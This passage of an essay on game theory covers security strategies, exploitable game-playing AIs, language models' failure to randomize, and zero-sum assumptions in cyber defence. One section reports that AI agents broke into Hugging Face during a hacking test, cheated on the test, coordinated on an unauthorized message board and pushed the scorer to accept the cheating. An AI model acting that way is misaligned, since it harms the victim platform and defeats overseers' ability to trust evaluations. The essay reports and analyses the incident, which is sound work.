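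The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack, particularly when KataGo searched deeply, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks impractical to find. That would be useful protection against opponents with limited resources, but not a guarantee like the theorem's, which holds against any opponent.

### Superhuman Stratego

In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. With this much hidden information, players need to bluff and randomize. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned an approximate Nash equilibrium through self-play and reached the level of human experts.

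A program called Ataraxos has since done much better. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). They trained it for a few thousand dollars, about 1/500th of the computing cost of the earlier effort. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

The match was a better test of exploitability than most. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. A three-time world champion considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. But 20 games is a short search for weaknesses. The Go community had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses that their automated attack found. The Stratego result is strong evidence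 that people will struggle to beat Ataraxos, but it is little guide to how well a program trained specifically against Ataraxos could do.

Sokota and colleagues push the program towards random play early in training, then gradually reduce that push. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit.

The pattern is similar in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results don't show whether the agent is exploitable. Its 85 losses may be due to luck, which can decide individual games when players have to guess at hidden information, and its 221 wins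 don't rule out a weakness that an opponent could exploit.

These programs and the limit poker strategy all learned through self-play, but only the poker strategy has a computed worst case. By von Neumann's theorem, a strategy with the best possible guarantee exists in all of these games, but a program that learns to approximate it doesn't automatically have that guarantee. The program might be nearly unexploitable, like the poker strategy, or lose almost every game to the right opponent, like KataGo. An argument that a careful AI will stay competitive because it plays a security strategy therefore needs evidence of how close the AI comes to one.

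### Language models and coin tosses

A security strategy usually requires a player to randomize, and the language models that many AI agents now run on are surprisingly bad at this. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight models in this test tended to choose whichever answer was assigned the higher probability, even if the difference was slight.

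Yang and Zhang also used a zero-sum game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The matcher wins or loses $1.50 when it chooses heads and $1.00 when it chooses tails, so its security strategy is to choose heads 40% of the time. The models could work out the right mixture but failed to carry it out. A model that always chooses tails instead of mixing loses $1.00 a game to an opponent who notices, when it could have broken even.

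*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested whether models choose to randomize separately from whether they can. Weaker models played predictably whatever the prompt. Stronger models randomized more, especially when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium, but when they faced weaker opponents they stopped randomizing so they could exploit the opponents' patterns. That may be sensible, but the models had no set limit on how much they could risk by doing it.

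In the most recent of these tests, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played a matching game with a constant total payoff, in which both players should choose each action half the time. When the models reasoned before answering but had no way to generate random numbers, they chose the action listed first in the prompt at least 96% of the time in the matching role. An opponent who knew the order could earn nearly a third more than the game's value to that opponent.

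Foster then raised the matcher's prize for one action to four times its original size. The players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, but in equilibrium the matcher still plays each action half the time, because that mixture has to keep the opponent indifferent. The models chose the action with the bigger prize in 95 to 99.7% of replies. Human subjects in an earlier experiment had chosen it 96% of the time.

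Showing the models their own past choices made them look more random without making them less predictable. When asked to choose between two actions with equal probability ten times in a row, Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, so anyone who had seen the first nine choices would have known the tenth. An attacker could predict some of the choices of a defender with this habit.

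A random-number tool partly solves the problem. When Foster gave the models one and told them which probabilities to use, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, though, the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions in the constant-total version and in only 7% when one prize was larger. To measure how much an opponent could gain from the models' play, Foster used half of each model's answers to choose the opponent's best reply and tested that reply on the other half. Against four of the six models, the opponent earned about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the games did not have a constant total, so the opponent's gain is not always the model's loss, and the percentages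 are only a rough guide to exploitability.

If the game is small enough to write down, a developer can avoid most of these failures by computing the mixture with a linear program and having ordinary software make the random draw. In larger games the model also has to choose the strategy, and its errors are likely to be shared by other agents that run on it. Foster points out that an opponent who learns one agent's habits may be able to use them against all the others.

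## Games with shared interests or more than two players

A player who carries out its security strategy without error gets at least its security level in any game, however many opponents it has and whatever they want. In a two-player zero-sum game, it could not expect more than that against a maximizer. In other games it often could. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, give a small example, with the row player's payoff listed first:

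| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |

The column player's security strategy is Right, which guarantees it a payoff of 3, while Left might give it only 1. But the row player does better with Top than with Bottom in either column, so a row player who maximizes its own payoff always plays Top, and Left would then give the column player 5. Playing Right instead of Left therefore lowers both players' payoffs by 2. The column player would do worse with Left only if the row player gave up 3 of its own payoff to harm it.

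*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that the total payoff is not fixed in most interesting international conflicts. Pure conflict would arise in a war of complete extermination, but "otherwise not even in war". Schelling defines winning as doing well by one's own values rather than doing better than the adversary, and bargaining or avoiding mutual damage can often achieve that.

### The competitive part and the common part

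In a preface written twenty years later, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a former British Labour minister. Strachey had always assumed that conflict and common interest were essentially separable, even when both were present, and the book changed his mind.

The payoffs themselves are easy to separate. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write the payoffs a and b in each cell of a two-player game as

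(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2) + ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2).

The first pair on the right adds up to zero, so these pairs form a zero-sum game across the whole table, which is the competitive part. The second pair gives both players the same amount, and these pairs form the common part.

In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

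| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First vendor at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $400 between them. They would have earned $680 together if the second vendor had gone to the airport. In that cell, the common part is 340 for each vendor, and the competitive part is 260 for the first and −260 for the second.

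The range of the common part (its highest value minus its lowest) is a simple measure of how far a game is from zero-sum. It is 0 in any constant-sum game. For the vendors, the common part ranges over 260 dollars and the competitive part over 240, so their shared and opposing interests are about equally large. In the game with Top and Bottom, the common part ranges over 3.5 and the competitive part over only 1.

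This gauge also limits how much caution can cost. Let c be the common part, and let δ be its range. Since the two payoffs in a cell add up to 2c, the opponent's payoff is 2c minus the player's own payoff u. Suppose the player uses a strategy p, a maximizer who knows this responds with q, and q′ is the response that would have hurt the player most. The maximizer likes q at least as much as q′, so

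2c(p, q) − u(p, q) ≥ 2c(p, q′) − u(p, q′),

which gives

u(p, q) ≤ u(p, q′) + 2δ.

The payoff u(p, q′) is the amount p guarantees, which is at most the security level. So no strategy can earn more than 2δ above the security level against such an opponent. A cautious player therefore gives up at most 2δ, which makes cautious play close to optimal when the game is nearly zero-sum.

The limit works in only one direction, because a large common part doesn't prove that a cautious player gives up much. In the earlier case where the attacker gains ten times what the defender loses, the common part ranges from 0 to 13.5, although the players' interests are still exactly opposed. So it makes sense to put the payoffs in comparable units first. Even then, a game with a large common part can have the same best responses as a zero-sum game. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) splits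 games more finely, into four parts, one of which has the same incentives as both a zero-sum game and a game of pure common interest.

Strachey was still right to change his mind, because a vendor's single choice of location determines both parts, so the vendor cannot play them separately. Kalai and Kalai show how the vendors can overcome this problem if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. The vendors choose the locations with the largest common part, worth $340 to each, and use a payment to bring the competitive part to its minimax value, which is $100 in the first vendor's favour. The first vendor sells at the beach for $600 and pays the second $160 to stay at the airport, so the first ends up with $440 and the second with $240.

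Worst-case reasoning therefore has a different use in a game with shared interests. It gives each player's security level, which is the least that player should accept in a bargain. The vendors' security levels are $300 and $100. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) quotes a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern describe the solution of a two-player general-sum game as every division of the largest possible total that gives each player at least its security level. Without enforceable agreements, though, the vendors again end up at the beach with $400.

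### A game in which equilibrium pays no more than caution

It might seem that a player in a general-sum game should simply play an equilibrium strategy instead of a security strategy. A game from *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, which Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, works through, shows why this isn't obvious:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

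The best responses form a cycle, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Each player must keep the other indifferent, so the row player plays Top half the time and the column player plays Left one time in three. The expected payoffs are then 2/3 for the row player and 1/2 for the column player.

If the row player plays Top with probability p, it expects 2p against Left and 1 − p against Right. Its security strategy is to set p = 1/3, which makes these equal and gives it an expected payoff of 2/3 whatever the column player does. This equals its equilibrium payoff, but its equilibrium strategy does not guarantee that much. Playing Top half the time gives it an expected payoff of 1 against Left but only 1/2 against Right. Similarly, the column player's security strategy is to play each column half the time, which guarantees its equilibrium payoff of 1/2, while its equilibrium strategy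 guarantees only 1/3.

Each player's equilibrium strategy in this game is instead a hold-down strategy, meaning one that makes the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible. By playing Top half the time, the row player ensures that the column player cannot get more than 1/2. Holding the opponent down is the same as protecting oneself in a zero-sum game, but here the two require different mixtures, even though the common part ranges only from 1/2 to 1.

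The same thing happens in the two-server game if the attacker gains 1 from hitting either server when it is unprotected. The defender's losses are still 3 and 1, so its security strategy still protects A three times in four and limits its expected loss to 3/4. In equilibrium, however, the defender protects A only half the time, which makes the attacker indifferent between the servers. The defender's expected loss is also 3/4 in equilibrium, but it would rise to 1.5 if the attacker deviated and always attacked A.

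Game theorists have disagreed about what to do in such games. The economist John Harsanyi called them "unprofitable" because equilibrium play gives the players no more than they could guarantee themselves. He argued in 1966 that rational players should use their security strategies. Ismail writes that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, although security strategies seemed preferable to them. Sorin finds no strong argument for playing the equilibrium strategy when the game is played only once.

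Harsanyi's advice undermines itself if everyone expects it to be followed. A column player who knows that the row player will play Top one time in three should always play Left, for an expected payoff of 2/3 instead of 1/2. A row player who foresees this should always play Top, for a payoff of 2. But a row player who follows the advice anyway still gets 2/3. The advice seems sound for a player who is unsure what the opponent will do, since the equilibrium strategy offers the same expected payoff with a worse guarantee.

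The advice is also fragile. Ismail shows this by adding a third action, "trick", for each player in a similar game where the security levels are 3 and 4. A player who chooses trick always gets 0, and the other player takes a tiny loss unless they choose it too. Every old strategy now risks that loss, so trick is the only security strategy, and two cautious players each get 0. But a rational opponent expecting 3 or 4 would have no reason to give that up to inflict a tiny loss, so the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium.

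Ismail's remedy is to plan only for harm that the opponent would have a reason to do. In *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020), players judge a possible agreement by the worst payoff they could get if others either kept to it or broke it for their own benefit. One of his examples, restricted to pure strategies, has an equilibrium that gives each player 5, while every action guarantees only 0. An agreement that gives each player 100 is not an equilibrium, because each could get 105 by breaking it. But the other player would still get 100, so a cautious player can safely agree. This caution assumes more about opponents than von Neumann's does, and it fails against an opponent who is willing to accept a lower payoff to do harm.

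### Does zero-sum thinking harm the people who use it?

Informally, a game is positive-sum if the players can do better together than by treating it as a fight over a fixed total. The standard view is that people who treat positive-sum situations as zero-sum harm themselves. Hargreaves Heap and Seven trace this view to Adam Smith, who attacked the mercantilists for supporting tariffs that made their own countries poorer. In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman added the evolutionary argument that a company that does not act as if it were maximizing profit will not survive in a competitive market, so competition should weed out worse decision rules over time.

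Hargreaves Heap and Seven test the received view on people who apply a rule from zero-sum games to every game they play. One such rule is to always use a hold-down strategy, which limits the opponent's payoff. For this rule, their result supports the received view. They prove that each player gets at least as much in any equilibrium as when both players use hold-down strategies. In a positive-sum game, a player who tries to limit the opponent's payoff will usually limit their own too.

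Always using a security strategy is a different matter. Write M for a player who does this and N for one who plays its equilibrium strategy, and let u(M, N) be what an M player gets when it meets an N player. Hargreaves Heap and Seven look for games in which

u(M, M) > u(N, N) and u(M, N) ≥ u(N, M).

The first condition means that two cautious players do better together than two equilibrium players. The second means that a cautious player does at least as well as an equilibrium player when the two meet. One of their games satisfies both:

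| | z | y | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z** | 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 8, 7 |
| **y** | 3, 4 | 5, 5 | 9, 2 |
| **x** | 7, 8 | 2, 9 | 1, 1 |

If players can use only pure strategies, the security strategy is z, which guarantees 4, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose y. Two cautious players get 6 each, and two equilibrium players get 5 each. When a cautious player meets an equilibrium player, the cautious one gets 4 and the other gets 3.

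If cautious and equilibrium players meet their own type equally often, the two conditions ensure that cautious players earn more on average. But when players are paired at random, they meet their own type equally often only if the two types are equally common. If the numbers in the table are treated as amounts, cautious players in a randomly paired population earn more on average only if they make up more than a quarter of it. A lone cautious player among equilibrium players gets 4, but would get 5 by playing as they do. The second condition can hold despite this loss because it compares the cautious player's payoff with its opponent's, which is even lower, and not with what the cautious player could have earned.

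Another of their games does not have this problem. In it, a cautious player gets 5.75 against an equilibrium player, the same as another equilibrium player would, and 6.125 against another cautious player. Even a few cautious players could therefore establish themselves in a population of equilibrium players, so the received view is not true in general.

### How often mutual caution wins

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also determine when two security strategies can pay both players more than every equilibrium does. This is impossible when each player has only two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. Every equilibrium pays each player at least its security level, so the security strategies would have to pay each player more than that level. The proof shows that whenever they do so in a two-by-two game, there is also a pure equilibrium that pays at least one player as much as the security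 strategies do.

Once both players have at least two actions and one of them has three, mutual caution can win, and not just by a numerical coincidence. Such games occupy a region of positive volume in the space of possible payoffs, so the result usually survives small changes to the numbers. The proof uses this game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
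| **Bottom** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player plays Top half the time, and the column player plays Left and Right half the time each. The row player's expected payoff is 3/2 and the column player's is 2. The row player's security strategy is to play Top one-third of the time, and the column player's is to always play Left. If both use their security strategies, each has an expected payoff of 7/3, which is more than either gets in the equilibrium.

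The column player would never gain by choosing Middle over Left, but the row player guards against Middle anyway by playing Bottom more often. Without Middle, the row player's security strategy would be to play Top three times in four. The gain from mutual caution arises because playing Bottom more often happens to benefit both players when the column player chooses Left.

The theorem compares two cautious players with two equilibrium players, so it does not show that a cautious player does well against a maximizer. In this game, the column player's best response to the cautious row player is Right, which gives the column player 8/3 and the row player 2/3, less than half the row player's equilibrium payoff. The cautious column player does better, because the row player's best response to Left is Bottom, which gives both players 3. By contrast, in the game with x, y and z, the best response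 to the cautious strategy z is x, which gives the responder 7 and the cautious player 8. Whether caution lowers a player's payoff against a maximizer therefore depends on the game, and the paper has no general theorem on this.

In a model of an arms race, a cautious player can lose little compared with equilibrium play. Each of two players divides 100 units between weapons and production, and they then share their total production in proportion to their weapons. In equilibrium, each puts 50 units into weapons and receives 50. A cautious player prepares for a rival that puts everything into weapons. Its best choice is to put only about 41 units into weapons, because arming more heavily would leave too little to share. Two cautious players therefore receive about 59 each. If one of them instead faces a maximizer who knows its plan, the maximizer puts about 50 units into weapons and receives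 59, while the cautious player receives 49.6, less than 1% below its equilibrium payoff.

If either of two players can protect a system that both rely on, each is tempted to leave the work to the other. A cautious player assumes the other will do nothing and protects the system as if alone. Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that this caution helps both players when protection is worth little relative to its cost, because it prevents free-riding, but that both spend too much once the relative value passes a certain point.

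To find how often mutual caution is better than equilibrium play and how often it is worse, they examined all 60,480 different symmetric games with three actions per player in which the payoffs are the ranks 1 to 9. About 93% have at least one pure equilibrium. Among these, mutual caution is better for both players than every pure equilibrium in 1.83% of games, while some pure equilibrium is better for both than mutual caution in 54.25%. Games with several equilibria inflate the second figure, because the players might fail to settle on the good one. In games with only one pure equilibrium, that equilibrium coincides with mutual caution in 73% of cases, is better for both players in 23% and is worse for both in 4%.

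Hargreaves Heap and Seven take these results to show that neither rule is superior overall. Each rule does sometimes win, but when the two differ in games with a single equilibrium, equilibrium play wins about six times as often. These results count possible games, and real situations may be distributed quite differently.

### Adding a player

Von Neumann and Morgenstern made any game zero-sum by adding a fictitious player who has no actions and loses whatever the others gain in total. The game with Top and Bottom then becomes a three-player zero-sum game in which the fictitious player loses 10 if the others choose Top and Left. Nothing changes for the two real players, so the cautious column player still gives up 2 against a maximizer.

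Security strategies are therefore not always optimal in three-player zero-sum games. If they were, they would also be optimal in every two-player game. When a zero-sum game has three or more players, we can infer almost nothing from its being zero-sum about whether any two of them have opposed interests.

The equivalence also fails when all three players are real and the rules are the same for each. Suppose each chooses heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two.

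A player who always chooses heads could lose 2 every time. Tossing a fair coin limits the average loss to 1. If the other two players match each other, the player matches them half the time and loses 1 on average. If the other two differ, the player gains 1. Any other mixture risks a larger average loss, so each player's security level is −1. The three security levels add up to −3, although the payoffs always add up to 0.

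Whether the other two can hold a player to −1 depends on how they coordinate. If they both always choose heads, the third player can match them and lose nothing. If they toss one coin in secret and both follow it, the third player is the odd one out half the time whatever it does, and loses 1 on average. If they randomize separately, the lowest they can hold the third player to is 0, even though the most that player can guarantee itself is −1. With two players, von Neumann's theorem rules out such a gap.

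Caution leads to losses here even when the other players are not hostile. Suppose two players have settled on heads and the third tosses a coin to be safe. Each of the first two expects 1/2 and would expect −1/2 from switching to tails, so both are already maximizing their own payoffs. The cautious player loses 1 per game on average but would lose nothing by choosing heads.

Cautious play fails here because this three-player zero-sum game has the incentives of a coordination game. A player cannot influence whether the other two match each other, so what it receives when they differ has no effect on its best choice. Only the penalty of 1 for each player it fails to match matters. All three choosing heads is therefore an equilibrium, and so is all three choosing tails. Unlike equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game, these are not interchangeable, because a player who follows the heads equilibrium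 while the others follow the tails equilibrium loses 2.

### Coalitions

If the players can make deals, the main question is who will side with whom. Any two players who coordinate their moves with a secret coin flip win 1 between them from the third, or 1/2 each. The third player would gain by offering one of them 3/4 to change sides and keeping 1/4 instead of losing 1. The abandoned partner can then make a better offer.

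No division of the payoffs stops this. A stable division would have to give each of the three pairs at least 1, the amount a pair can win by itself. Adding the three pairs' payoffs counts every player twice, so twice the total payoff would have to be at least 3, but the total is 0. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core, which is empty in this game.

A security strategy protects a player against the worst coalition that could form, but it does nothing to prevent that coalition from forming. A player might do much better by being a reliable coalition partner. Because the only possible partner in a two-player zero-sum game is the opponent, the two-player theory doesn't consider this option.

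Minimax reasoning can still be used to measure what each coalition could achieve. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, assess each player's position by considering the zero-sum game between each group of players and everyone else. The result reflects how much a player contributes, how much harm it can do, and how much it would lose by doing that harm.

Ismail applies his more selective kind of caution to coalitions too. In his example, three players can get 35, 30 and 25 alone. The first two can get 90 together, the first and third 80, and the second and third 70, while all three together get 110. The core is again empty. The Shapley value, a standard formula that divides the total according to players' average contributions, gives the first player about 44. The other two would then share only 66, so they would do better to leave and take 70, and the first player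 would get only 35. By Ismail's criterion, the first player makes a more cautious demand of 40, which leaves the others with exactly 70 and no reason to leave.

### Networks of two-player games and six-player poker

Part of the two-player theory extends to one class of games with many players. In these games, the players form a network, and each plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour but must choose the same action in all of them. A player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from these games. Cai, Candogan and colleagues show in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (2016) that if the payoffs across the whole network always add up to zero, linear programming can find an equilibrium, as it can in two-player zero-sum games.

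*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) restates the program. Its variables are a mixed strategy for each player i and a number vᵢ that is at least as large as the payoff from any of player i's actions. The program minimizes the sum of the vᵢ. Since the players' payoffs add up to zero, this sum is at least the total they could gain by each switching to a best response. It can therefore reach zero only at an equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching. The constraints are linear because each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in two-player games.

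*On minmax theorems for multiplayer games* notes that without this structure, finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is already as hard as the general problem of finding equilibria, for which nobody knows an efficient method. It describes separable games as essentially the broadest class of multiplayer constant-sum games in which one can realistically hope to compute equilibria efficiently.

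Even in these networks, cautious play need not be optimal play. Cai and colleagues show that different equilibria can have different payoffs and that an equilibrium strategy need not be a security strategy. For example, suppose a middleman between two neighbours can either take 1 from the first and pass it to the second, or do nothing. Its game with each neighbour is zero-sum, and it ends up with 0 either way, so both choices are equilibria. But the neighbours' payoffs depend entirely on which one it picks. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who is indifferent between its actions in equilibrium cannot change the opponent's payoff by switching among them, because the opponent's payoff is the negative of its own.

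Methods from two-player theory can work well in games where the theory's guarantees don't apply. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in a test that included 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It learned through self-play, as the two-player poker programs had.

The rules of poker probably helped, because they forbid players to collude. If two players secretly shared their cards and coordinated their bets, the others could lose money on average even if they played perfectly. It probably also helped that most players fold early, so many hands soon become contests between two people.

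## Attack and defence of computer systems

Cyber conflict looks more zero-sum than most kinds of conflict. An attacker wants to get into a system, a defender wants to keep the attacker out, and only one of them can succeed. If the conflict were purely zero-sum, a defender who planned for the worst would give up nothing against a capable attacker.

Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, list jamming, eavesdropping and denial-of-service attacks among the problems that researchers have modelled as zero-sum games, but they list cyber intrusion between nations and selfish behaviour in shared networks as prisoner's dilemmas, in which both sides can end up worse off. One of their zero-sum examples is an attacker who tries to disrupt a service as much as possible while using as few resources as possible. But the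 defender does not gain the resources that the attacker uses, so a game that includes them is no longer zero-sum.

These costs can help a cautious defender. Suppose the attacker in the two-server game may also stay away, and each attack costs it 0.8. If the defender plays its security strategy, protecting A with probability 3/4, an attack gains only 3/4 on average, so the attacker stays away. The defender then loses nothing, although the strategy guarantees only a loss of at most 3/4.

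### Security games

Korzhyk and colleagues study a model called a security game, in which the two sides can value targets differently. The attacker chooses a target. The defender has a limited number of resources, such as patrols or monitoring tools, and chooses which targets to protect, possibly at random. Each side's payoff depends on whether the attacked target is protected. The only requirement is that protecting it helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

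Police at Los Angeles airport have used a program based on this model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used another to assign marshals to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues write that security games "are not zero-sum in deployed applications". An attacker may care about the cost of an attack or its propaganda value, and these may matter little to the defender. Both sides can even gain if the attacker switches from a sensitive, heavily protected target to an unprotected one that the defender hardly values.

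In one example, a defender can protect only one of three targets. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an unprotected target and 0 for attacking a protected one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and 0 if the attack succeeds.

| Defender's strategy | Probability of protecting targets 1, 2, 3 | Defender's guarantee | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
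| **Security strategy** | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 6/11 | 9/11 |
| **Hold-down strategy** | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The security strategy protects target 1 most because the defender gains least from catching an attack there and so needs a higher chance of catching one. The hold-down strategy ignores the defender's payoffs and makes the three targets equally unattractive to the attacker.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in every security game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly its minimax strategies, those that minimise the attacker's best achievable payoff. The defender's expected gain from protecting a target is the probability of an attack there multiplied by how much protection improves the defender's payoff if the attack happens. The game becomes zero-sum if the defender is given the attacker's payoffs with the signs reversed. This changes how much protection improves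 the defender's payoff at each target, but rescaling the attack probabilities cancels out the change, so the defender ranks its strategies as before. The attacker's best responses also stay the same because its payoffs have not changed. The defender therefore has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, and in the zero-sum game these are its minimax strategies. It also follows that the original game's equilibria are interchangeable, as in a zero-sum game.

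In the three-target game, the defender's expected payoff in equilibrium is 6/11, which its security strategy guarantees. If the attacker cannot see the defender's mixture, the hold-down strategy therefore offers the same expected payoff but a worse guarantee, as in Aumann and Maschler's two-by-two game.

### Committing when the attacker may not be watching

The hold-down strategy is more attractive if the defender can commit to it visibly. Suppose the defender lets the attacker see that it protects target 3 slightly less often than the other two. The attacker then chooses target 3, where a catch is worth 3, and the defender's expected payoff is almost 1 instead of 6/11.

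A defender often can't tell whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues show that if any resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect just some of them, every strategy that is optimal for the defender against an observant attacker is also an equilibrium strategy against one who can't observe it. It is therefore a best response to an unobservant attacker who plays an equilibrium strategy.

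Airport patrols meet the condition because each protects one place at a time, but air marshals don't because they have to fly complete tours. In an example with this kind of restriction, a single patrol can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker would never choose target 3 or 4, and the defender would much prefer an attack on target 1 to one on target 2.

| | Protected | Unprotected |
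|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's payoff at target 1** | 2 | 5 |
| **Attacker's payoff at target 2** | 3 | 4 |

If the attacker is watching, the defender should protect targets 1 and 2 only half the time. Each target is then worth 3.5 to the attacker, and more protection would push the attacker towards target 2. The patrol spends the other half guarding targets that nobody would attack. If the attacker is not watching, guarding those targets achieves nothing, and the equilibrium strategy is to protect targets 1 and 2 all the time.

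Computer defences probably meet the condition more often than air marshals do, since a defender can usually turn off monitoring on one server without affecting the rest. But the result also assumes that the attacker hits only one target. When Korzhyk and colleagues let the attacker hit several, the optimal commitment was not part of any equilibrium in a relatively large number of games. This is a serious limitation for computer networks, where an automated attacker can hit many machines at once.

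### An attacker with its own priorities

To choose an optimal commitment, the defender also needs to know what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker in the two-server game gains 1 from attacking A when it is unprotected and 3 from attacking B when it is unprotected, while the defender's losses are still 3 and 1 respectively. Perhaps A runs the defender's most important service, and B holds data that the attacker can sell.

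If the defender protects A with probability p, the attacker gains 1 − p on average from attacking A and 3p from attacking B, so it prefers B whenever p is above 1/4. The defender's security strategy sets p to 3/4, so the attacker chooses B and the defender loses 3/4 on average. But if the defender visibly protects A with probability just over 1/4, the attacker still chooses B, which is now protected almost three-quarters of the time, and the defender loses only about 1/4 on average.

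This plan is risky because the defender may be wrong about the attacker. An attacker who only wants to hurt the defender will attack A, which is open almost three-quarters of the time, and the defender will lose about 9/4.

| Probability of protecting A | Loss if the attacker prefers B | Loss if the attacker wants to hurt the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Just over 1/4 | About 1/4 | About 9/4 |

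Let s be the probability that the attacker really does prefer B. The visible plan has a lower expected loss than the security strategy if

s × 1/4 + (1 − s) × 9/4 < 3/4, which gives s > 3/4.

The defender should adopt the plan only if it is more than 75% sure of the attacker's aims. A compromise such as protecting A half the time has the same threshold, because each reduction of d in the probability of protecting A lowers the expected loss by d if the attacker prefers B and raises it by 3d if the attacker is hostile.

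Watching the attacker may not make the defender more certain. As long as the defender uses its security strategy, a hostile attacker expects the same 3/4 from either server, so it can attack B every day without lowering its expected payoff and wait for the defender to relax. In a long contest, the defender can return to its security strategy after the first attack on A, and it loses an extra 3/2 on average from being deceived. The defender has no such chance to recover if a single successful attack would be decisive.

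The defender might also know the attacker's priorities but misjudge their strength. If the attacker values B at 2.5 instead of 3 and the defender protects A with probability 0.26, the attacker will hit A. Protecting A with probability 0.3 instead adds less than 0.05 to the expected loss and works against any attacker who values B more than 7/3 times as much as A.

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of errors in the defender's estimates of the attacker's values. In its security game, the defender commits to a randomized plan for intercepting drones over a city, and the attacker responds. Across six cities, the method did 34% better on average than a simple rule for chasing attackers when the defender knew the attacker's values, and 41% better when the defender's estimates were off by up to 10%. Six cities are too few to conclude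 that errors help, but small errors did not remove the advantage. The experiment doesn't cover a defender who is wrong about which targets the attacker wants most.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The break-in shows that an attacker's aims can be far from harming the victim. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how the agents coordinated on an unauthorized shared message board.

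Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarizes the findings in a post with the same title. The agents were taking a test of their hacking abilities, and within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on it. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating.

The agents' gain did not depend on how much Hugging Face lost. A more secure scoring program might have removed their reason to attack, even with no added protection for Hugging Face's servers. In a zero-sum game, the defender cannot benefit in this way, because the attacker's motive is the defender's loss.

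However, the security strategy may still be the best choice for a defender who cannot list its attackers' possible aims, even if the conflict is not zero-sum. Such a defender can hardly be 75% sure of any one aim. Hugging Face had little reason to expect attackers who wanted to influence a test score. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) gives disruption, data theft and keeping access to a system as typical aims, and a defender who considered only these would have missed what the agents wanted. One incident is also weak evidence of how often attackers have such unusual aims.

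### Why models still assume zero-sum conflict

Some recent models of cyber defence are zero-sum because they count only whether the attack succeeds. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, use one to guide AI agents. The model is based on an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a system. The attacker is already somewhere inside and moves towards a critical target, while the defender inspects one point at a time. The defender's payoff is its chance of catching the attacker, and the attacker's is 1 minus that chance. The defender chooses the mixture of inspections that minimises the attacker's best chance of success.

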